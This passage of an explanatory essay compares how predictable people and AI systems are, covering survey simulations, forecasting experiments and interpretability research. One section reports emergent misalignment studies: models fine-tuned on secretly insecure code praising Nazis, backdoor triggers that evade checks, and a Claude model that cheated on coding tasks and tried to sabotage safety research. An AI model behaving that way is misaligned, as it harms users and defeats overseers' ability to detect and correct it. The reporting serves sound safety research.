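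*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that rewording moral scenarios also reduced the agreement between language models and people, though Centaur did better than some other models. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind and mostly don't dispute its record of predicting the next choice. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed on Centaur's simulated choices can also apply to real people, so even the choices it generates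 on its own seem to be of some use.

### How often people agree with themselves

People don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, so a forecaster can hardly expect to match every answer. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took a long survey of social attitudes twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

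Park and colleagues then asked a language model to answer 150 of the questions as each person would. They have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which they only prompted. They also trained a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. These were the results:

| What the forecaster used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
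| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, but with Qwen3.5-27B, trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |

The demographic details, such as age, race and political orientation, barely helped. A simulation that used them agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person than with the actual person. When a simulation used the interview and survey answers instead, it agreed with the actual person more often than with that generic simulation.

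Papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quote the study's original headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. This is easy to misread as 85% of answers correct, and it makes modest forecasts look impressive. On the newer figures, people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Guessing this way, with no knowledge of the person, would therefore score about 75% on the headline measure. A better comparison uses that guessing as the baseline. The interview and survey answers took the model from 59.3% to 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way to people's agreement with themselves.

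People's self-agreement is a useful guide to how accurate forecasters can be, but forecasters can exceed it. Suppose someone is unsure about a question and answers at random, saying yes 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. The forecaster does better than the person's own earlier answer because that answer was sometimes the less common one. Self-agreement also falls if people change their minds during the two weeks.

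The simulations were much less successful when participants played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the version with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, so a two-hour account of someone's life and opinions didn't help the model predict what that person would do in these games. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The language model tended to make choices that earned more money than people's real choices did.

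When forecasting groups, the simulations correctly showed which of five experiments had larger effects, but typically overestimated their size about fivefold. They also understated how much people's opinions varied. The direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, on the kinds of survey it had trained on.

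### Why people manage with one another

Mark Bailey gives the usual explanation in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay that Scientific American republished. He argues that people can largely predict one another because they share the same human experience and care about how others see them and what they ought to do. He calls AI "alien" by contrast. He imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. Most human drivers would instinctively avoid the child, but passengers can't assume that the car will.

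An earlier study described by Binz and colleagues offers some support for Bailey's contrast. People predicted the moves of human players better than those of an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur, a model trained on human choices, showed the same pattern and was right 64% of the time for humans and 35% for the artificial player. But an artificial player in an economic game is very different from a chatbot trained on an enormous amount of human writing and on people's ratings of its answers. Bailey's contrast is too sharp for chatbots, though one that sounds human may not behave like a human in an emergency.

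People can also predict strangers from quite different backgrounds, so shared experience can't explain everything. A passenger expects a bus driver to stop at the next stop without knowing the driver's background, because the driver has a role, a timetable and an employer who can dismiss drivers who ignore it. Social norms work similarly, since anyone who jumps a queue can expect complaints. Roles, norms and incentives narrow what people are likely to do, much as permissions limit what software can do, but people can still act against these constraints.

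People also choose easy things to predict. Friends need to know whether someone will come to dinner on Friday, but they rarely need to forecast that person's grades six years ahead. They can also ask the guest about Friday, and a guest who falls ill can call to cancel. The Dutch survey shows how useful it can be to ask people about their plans, and a promise is even more useful if breaking it would embarrass the person who made it.

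### Wrong reasons and different judgements

People are less reliable when they explain why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. An observer who knew about this effect of position could have predicted the choices better than someone who believed the shoppers' explanations.

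In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Many of those who missed a swap explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down.

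These experiments involve small choices that people have little reason to think about, so they don't show that people are usually wrong about why they married or changed jobs. They also concern reasons for past choices. Someone can misunderstand why they want a child and still say correctly in a survey that they plan to have one.

Professionals in the same role may disagree more than clients expect. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A customer could be sure of receiving a quote, but the amount depended heavily on which underwriter prepared it. Identical copies of an AI system would mostly avoid this kind of disagreement.

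### Questioning AI as people question one another

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers note that people get along without inspecting one another's brains. They ask follow-up questions, look for contradictions and see whether someone's story holds up over time, rather than simply believing the reasons they hear. Chater and Myers propose that users do the same with AI systems, for example by asking what an answer would be if one assumption changed, and that they keep doing so after a system's release.

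The comparison between people and AI systems has limits. People share a cognitive architecture, so a person's explanation may be some evidence of how they reached a decision, whereas a language model's explanation may have no reliable connection with the computation that produced its answer. A capable person or AI system could also pass all the checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive the questioner.

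It is easier to test what would have happened in different circumstances with an AI system than with a person. A lawyer can only ask a witness what they would have done if the light had been green, but a developer can change the light to green in the input, run the same model again and see what it does, without relying on the model's description of its own behaviour.

For people, then, the answer depends heavily on the task and on what the forecaster knows:

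| What someone wants to predict | Level | Who can predict it, and how well |
|---|---|---|
| Where a person will be in a given hour | Single case | Anyone with months of location records: about 70% with a simple rule, and at most about 93% |
| A person's next choice in an experiment | Single case | A model that has seen the earlier choices: a probability of about 64% for the real choice |
| A person's answer to a survey question | Single case | A language model with a long interview and other answers: 72.8%, when people match themselves 79.5% of the time |
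| Whether a person will have a child within three years | Single case | A model that knows the person's plans: it finds about two-thirds of those who do |
| A child's school grades six years later | Single case | Nobody very well: the best of 160 teams reduced the typical error by about a tenth |
| Which way two groups' opinions differ | Aggregate | A model trained on similar surveys: about 84% |
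| Whether a bus driver will stop at the next stop | Broad result | Almost any passenger, from the driver's role alone |

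## Experiments on predicting AI systems from their past behaviour

The simplest way to find out whether people or AI systems are easier to predict is to ask the same observers to predict both at the same task. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Human control redressed*, using a video game in which the player has to land a spaceship on the moon.

### Guessing whether a spaceship will land

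The player fires a main engine and side engines to land the ship between two flags before time runs out. Kandul and colleagues had 119 students from Swiss universities play 30 rounds each. On average, about one attempt in ten succeeded, and most of the students never landed successfully.

The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a human player and 20 by an AI system. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through the flight, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. Correct guesses could earn money, and the students got no feedback between landings. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so that neither would be easier to predict simply because it rarely failed.

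Some students could see on the screen who was flying, and the others couldn't. They predicted these shares of the landings correctly:

| Students | Outcome of the landing | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was flying | Success | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Knew who was flying | Failure | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Did not know | Success | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Did not know | Failure | 57.5% | 66.2% |

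The human was easier to predict in every row. Knowing who was flying made little difference, so the word "AI" on the screen can't explain the gap. The gap probably comes from how the AI flew. Human players often tried to steady the ship in the middle of the screen and then bring it down between the flags. The AI tended to fly outside the flags first and then slide along the ground to the middle, a method it wasn't taught but found by playing a large number of games. A student who saw the ship heading away from the flags had good reason to expect a failure.

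Sixty per cent of the recordings ended in success, so always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. Students who knew whether the human or the AI was flying were right about 68% of the time for the human but only about 59% for the AI. They had watched at least half of the AI's flight, yet their predictions were no more accurate than always guessing "success", although without feedback they had no easy way to learn that successes were more common.

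The students didn't notice the gap. When asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for the AI as for the human. Better players were no better at predicting, but they thought they were. A student whose own landing rate was ten percentage points higher typically estimated their accuracy about two points higher.

This AI was a small network that could play only one game, and the session took about an hour. People who watched its landings to the end would probably soon learn that sliding along the ground can work. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well people predict an unfamiliar method, and gives some support to Bailey's view that shared experience helps people predict one another. A language model learns from human writing, so its methods may be more familiar, but people may then expect it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses.

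### What one answer tells people about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form an opinion of a chatbot after a few questions. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

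For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, shouldn't affect anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. When people did change their minds, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict fairly well. That model predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's opinion 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%.

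These habits make sense for judging people. Someone who can solve a difficult physics problem can nearly always do simple sums. But Llama-2, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed a short arithmetic question. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then got an almost identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the first, correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

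Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user soon learns this and asks it only for arithmetic, so all the answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve a hard problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

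To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well eight of them matched people's estimated expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.392. Because these scores were so close, it is safer to conclude only that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make it any easier to judge when wrong answers counted much more.

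### Wrong answers to easy questions

Later in 2024, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues) examined where language models make mistakes. (Lexin Zhou is also the first author of the paper with the six cars.) The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, questions about geography and science, and rearranging information such as timetables. They also estimated how hard each question would look to people.

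Questions that looked harder to people were generally harder for the models too, so people could roughly predict where the models would make mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which users could trust the models not to make them. None of the Llama models reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and only slightly on easy ones.

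The study gives addition as an example. The earliest models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could often add numbers with 50 digits, so people began to trust them and were surprised when one failed at "Add 3913 and 92". The early models were worse at arithmetic but easier to predict, because they failed consistently.

Early models also often failed to give anything that looked like an answer, which at least warned the user. Models later trained to follow instructions and be helpful gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked answers for the researchers often accepted wrong ones. They caught nearly all the mistakes only in easy additions and many of the anagrams, where anyone can check the answer quickly.

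All these models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools such as calculators. Later models do much better on many simple tests. GPT-4o, for example, scored 98.9% on questions about dates. Later work also suggests that part of the problem was how people measure difficulty. An anagram that looks easy to a person may be hard for a language model, which processes text as tokens rather than letters. A forecaster who knows what the model must do to answer a question should predict better than one who goes only by how hard the question looks.

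A model that can do a task may not do it every time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on automating medical assessments. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed outright in at least one other, so someone who had seen only one good run would have had no warning of the failure.

### Scoring questions by what they demand

A statistical forecaster can use far more past answers than a person can remember. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built one that compares the demands of a new question with those of questions the model has already got right or wrong. It needs no access to the model's weights or activations.

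The researchers wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. For example, a question with ten easy sums needs no more mathematical ability than a question with one, but it gives the model ten chances to make a mistake.

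In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, a solver has to understand that she doesn't know the marble has moved. This question might score 4 for understanding minds but 0 for mathematics, while a puzzle about which groups overlap might score 4 for logic and 0 for understanding minds.

GPT-4o gave 18 scores to each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Five people scored a sample of the questions, and their agreed scores were close to GPT-4o's. The researchers added a 19th number for how hard the answer would be to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck. They then gave the questions to all 15 models in the study. For each model, they trained a separate statistical program to estimate, from a question's 19 numbers, the probability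 that the model would answer correctly.

The main measure of these forecasts was a score called AUROC. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a better chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counted as half. A forecaster who knows only the model's average success rate gives every question the same chance and scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. A perfect forecaster scores 1.

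The forecasts scored an average of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. The score fell to 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks during training, and to 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. The stated probabilities differed from the real success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks, two on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.

For comparison, the researchers trained a Llama model to read each question in full and forecast whether the other models would get it right. It did as well as the forecaster with 19 numbers on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and further on new benchmarks. It had probably learned some clues that worked only for the questions in its training data. Training it took 300 hours on one graphics chip for each model, while the other forecaster took four seconds on a laptop processor.

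The scales also help to explain why a model can do well on one test and badly on another when both are meant to measure the same thing. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek got 90.5% of the questions right on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. Its measured ability in mathematical reasoning was 4.5, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right. Typical questions in the first benchmark were at level 2, and many in the second were at level 4 or 5.

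More capable models weren't always easier to forecast. In a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, with a score of 0.88, and the small, old models were the least predictable. But on new benchmarks, predictability scores fell most for the reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. The researchers attribute this largely to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail, but they haven't yet shown that adding harder questions would restore the lost accuracy.

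The forecasts also cover only whether an answer will be correct, not what a wrong answer will contain or what an agent will do over several hours of work.

### Inferring what a model believes

People often predict one another's decisions from beliefs. Most of us expect a colleague who thinks it will rain to take an umbrella. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the same approach works for language models. They asked whether an observer can estimate one number from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the model's other answers. They don't claim to settle whether a model really has beliefs.

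The researchers used three kinds of case, with 500 of each, and asked 16 separate questions about every case. In the first kind, the model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and considered which of two groups would show the higher result.

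Three of the questions asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test, and most of these came with a rule. The rule took one of three forms:

- **A threshold.** Act if the chance of the disease is above 20%.
- **Costs.** Missing a case of the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm.
- **A bet.** Acting wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

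These three rules lead to the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result. At a 20% chance of disease, the bet wins four points 20% of the time and loses one point 80% of the time, so it breaks even on average. A perfectly consistent model would act under all three rules if it put the chance at 30%, and under none of them if it put the chance at 10%.

Real models are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder treated the belief as a hidden number that affects every answer without fully determining it. They assumed that the model becomes more likely to act as the belief rises. Without some such restriction, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and finding one that fitted would mean nothing. Leaving out a constant that allows for a general tendency to act or not, their formula for decisions under a rule is

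odds of acting = (odds of the belief ÷ odds of the threshold)^β

Here β measures how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. Suppose the belief is 30% (odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43) and the threshold is 20% (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). The ratio of these odds is about 1.7. If β is 1, the odds of acting are also 1.7, so the model acts about 63% of the time. If β is 10, the odds are more than 200 to 1, and the model almost always acts.

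The researchers made their forecasts in three steps:

1. They took the model's answers to one set of cases and found the values of β and the other constants that fitted them best.
2. For each new case, they looked at some of the model's answers and worked out which beliefs would best explain them.
3. They used those beliefs to predict the answers that they had held back.

The formula worked well for the most capable of the nine models the researchers tested, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on held-out answers. In a harder test, they fitted the formula without any examples of one form of rule, one kind of case, or both, and used it to predict the decisions they had left out. For the best models, R² was still about 0.6 to 0.8. The weaker models were much less predictable, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

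A forecaster can often get most of this information with one question. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Even if a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable, its stated probability can be a good guide to its decisions, as people's stated plans were in the Dutch study of births.

The weaker models also changed their decisions when the researchers rephrased the same rule, often needing more confidence to act when it was stated as a bet than as a threshold. These differences mostly disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions came closest to the rules in its instructions. This goes against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that more intelligent systems are more surprising. When a capable model has a clear goal and follows instructions, people can use that goal to predict the outcome, as they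 can for the friend driving to the airport.

But a model's belief can change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about each case several times and give a probability each time. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote. An observer who has watched one copy of a model reason about a patient therefore knows less about what another copy will decide than their identical weights might suggest.

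These results concern single decisions with two possible outcomes and clear instructions, and the forecaster had already seen other answers about the same case. Predicting such decisions is much easier than forecasting a child's school grades six years ahead, so the higher R² doesn't show that AI systems are more predictable than people.

### A change that nobody expected

All the forecasts so far were about models that stayed the same. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the task.

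Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and later work on it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

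Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

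The 20% figure comes from questions that the researchers had picked because they brought out the effect. The rate was 6% on a set of questions they had fixed in advance, according to an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, on the podcast AXRP (2025). That is much lower, but still well above the original model's rate, which was almost zero across thousands of answers.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, so programming examples alone weren't the cause. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. The effect seems to have depended on the examples showing an assistant secretly giving insecure code to someone who trusted it.

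Evans told AXRP that the team found this by accident while testing whether models could describe their own habits. They asked the model trained on insecure code to rate how well aligned it was, and it gave itself a low score. Jan Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and started asking the model other questions. Evans at first suspected that the training had broken the model and made its answers random.

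In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said the team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict the result before they knew it. The respondents didn't expect it, and Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it. He gave no numbers for the survey, so we can't tell from it how surprised they were. The accidental discovery is better evidence that the result was unexpected, since researchers who expected such a result would probably have tested for it sooner.

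Other teams have since found the same effect after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and suggestions for dangerous sports. Evans described a more realistic test at Anthropic, in which a Claude model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. It then misbehaved in other ways, and tried to sabotage safety research when researchers there used it on a real project.

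### What a forecaster could have known beforehand

A forecaster who relied on exam questions would have had little warning that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would completely change its answers about dinner guests. According to Evans, the fine-tuning only slightly reduced the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, so forecasts of its exam answers might have remained fairly accurate. The 18 scales measure what a question requires, and none measures whether a model is likely to be malicious. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for such tendencies, but someone would first have to decide which tendencies to measure.

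The 6,000 examples also fitted more than one description of the model's new behaviour. It might have learned to write insecure code but otherwise remained helpful, or it might have learned to act like someone who wants to harm users. The model would answer the programming requests the same way in either case. As with the medical AI, only a different kind of question could show which description was right.

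In hindsight, a forecaster might have guessed the right answer by thinking about people. If we learned that a programmer secretly put security flaws into beginners' code, we would probably stop trusting them in other matters too. Evans similarly suggests that a broadly bad character may be easier for the model to learn, because its training data contain many descriptions of people who are bad in several ways and hardly any of people who are kind and honest except when writing Python code. He also suspects that stronger models show the effect more because they are better at identifying why the code is harmful.

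The comparison with people doesn't explain everything, though, because few people are as inconsistent as these models. The same model could choose Nazis for its dinner party in one answer and Gandhi and Martin Luther King in the next. Training the same model again on the same data also gave somewhat different rates of bad answers.

Researchers can now predict some emergent misalignment. They would expect a model trained to give secretly harmful advice in one subject to behave badly in others, and they know that bad answers become more common when a question resembles the training examples. For instance, the model trained on insecure code gave more bad answers when it had to write them as Python code. But researchers still can't predict how often a new model will misbehave. The rate was about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and Evans said, "ultimately we don't know why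 you get these numbers".

Checking a model after training is easier than predicting how the training will change it. A developer can ask the model a few hundred varied questions in minutes, and would probably have noticed the shocking answers. But this check works only if the questions bring out the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A developer who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

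## How much of a neural network can be read

A developer who can't find a hidden trigger by asking questions might still find it in the network's weights and activations, depending on how much of the network people can explain. In late 2026, researchers' figures ranged from about 90% of a model's neurons to less than 0.01% of its workings. These figures measure different things, and both depend on what researchers mean by reading a network.

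### What makes a neuron fire

A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a huge number of texts or images through the network, collect the ones that make the neuron fire most strongly, and look for what they have in common. If these are all passages about the Titanic, researchers might call it a Titanic neuron. They can then write a new passage about the Titanic to see whether the neuron fires, or switch the neuron off to see what changes.

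In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and describe them separately, because different kinds of input can produce each one.

The pattern in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can depend on which texts the researchers used. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to share a clear theme. When the researchers used a different collection of sentences, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence.

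The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also show only what it responds to, not what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a small Llama model that fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

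### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron fire can't tell from that neuron alone which of the things it responds to the network has detected.

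Language models looked even less readable. In 2023, an OpenAI project used a language model to explain another model's neurons and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls this figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Also in 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any idea of what it did.

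The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Two neurons, for example, can store three concepts:

| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 |
| France | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network can check for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's numbers and adding the results. If the text is only about France, the check for France gives 0.5² + 0.87², or about 1. The checks for chess and rain both give about −0.5, and the network can ignore negative results, so it detects only France.

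Superposition works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. If a text is about chess in France, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the checks for chess and France each give only about 0.5. If the text also mentions rain, the activations cancel to zero and the network detects none of the three concepts. A network with thousands of neurons in a layer has much more room, so it can overlap a great many concepts with little interference.

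Both neurons in the table respond to France and rain, so neither stands for a single concept. If real networks work like this, researchers need to look for features, the combinations of activations that stand for chess, France and rain, instead of studying one neuron at a time.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these features. It takes a list of the original model's activations, x, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of activations, and the rebuilt list, x̂, is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its feature's strength. In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

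‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, whose size researchers set by choosing λ. The penalty makes the autoencoder rebuild each list of activations from only a few features. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands at once, and they wouldn't have to mean anything. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one stands for, much as they do with neurons.

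The penalty also makes the copy less accurate. Suppose only one feature is present, its true strength is s, and its pattern has length 1. The autoencoder then minimizes its loss by assigning the feature a strength of s − λ/2. If λ is 1, a feature with a true strength of 3 comes out as 2.5, and a feature with a strength of 0.4 disappears. Researchers can lower λ to keep more weak features, but then more features are active at once and the result is harder to read. Newer designs avoid shrinking the strong features, but still have to trade accuracy against the number of active features.

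Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by putting its rebuilt activations back into the model and checking how well the model still predicts text. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following features through several layers would require inserting several autoencoders, which might reduce performance even more.

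According to AI Frontiers, autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the company gave them lower priority in March 2025. That December, Neel Nanda and other members of its interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards specific safety problems on which they could measure progress.

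### Following a fact from Dallas to Austin

Features are more useful to a researcher who knows how they affect one another. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin".

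The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. To find out, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, which imitates what the model's neurons do using features that are easier to read.
2. They ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They also kept track of the part that the transcoder failed to imitate.
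3. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped similar ones, which left a diagram small enough to read.
4. They changed some of the features in the original model to check whether the diagram was right.

In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city features together raised the score for "Austin". The diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used some memorised association as well.

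The best evidence came from the last step, in which the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a different prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", as it should if it uses the state to find the capital. A model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would be unlikely to give that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered just part of what the model did. Each explanation also started from a particular prompt, so a diagram of how the model handled a prompt about Dallas doesn't show how it would answer a question about tax law.

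### Were the neurons readable all along?

Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the early evidence. He helped make the case for superposition in 2020 with Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, and has since joined the interpretability company Goodfire. In his essay, he blames the confusion on flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and says that weak tools for studying the network made it worse.

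The cat-and-car neuron is one of his examples. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata found the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026) adds that fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also excite it, while round things like balls and wheels push its response in the negative direction. The older tools generated an image to excite the neuron as much as possible. Because InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur often appeared in these images whether or not they were necessary to excite the neuron.

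Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit he and Olah had used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to pass into unrelated dog neurons. According to Leiphone, those neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera, which can be true of a car or a dog.

If the architecture makes neurons hard to read, a better architecture should make them easier to read. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis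 suggests they should. In an extreme test described by Leiphone, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. One of the ten neurons then detected curves at the different angles that ten separate neurons had detected before.

These experiments are good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. Language models have to store far more unrelated facts, so Cammarata examined them separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the numbers depend on how strongly a neuron has to fire before it counts, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

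The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests. The OpenAI project studied an older model and used a different measure, so better tools, newer models and a looser definition of "one job" may all have contributed to the rise.

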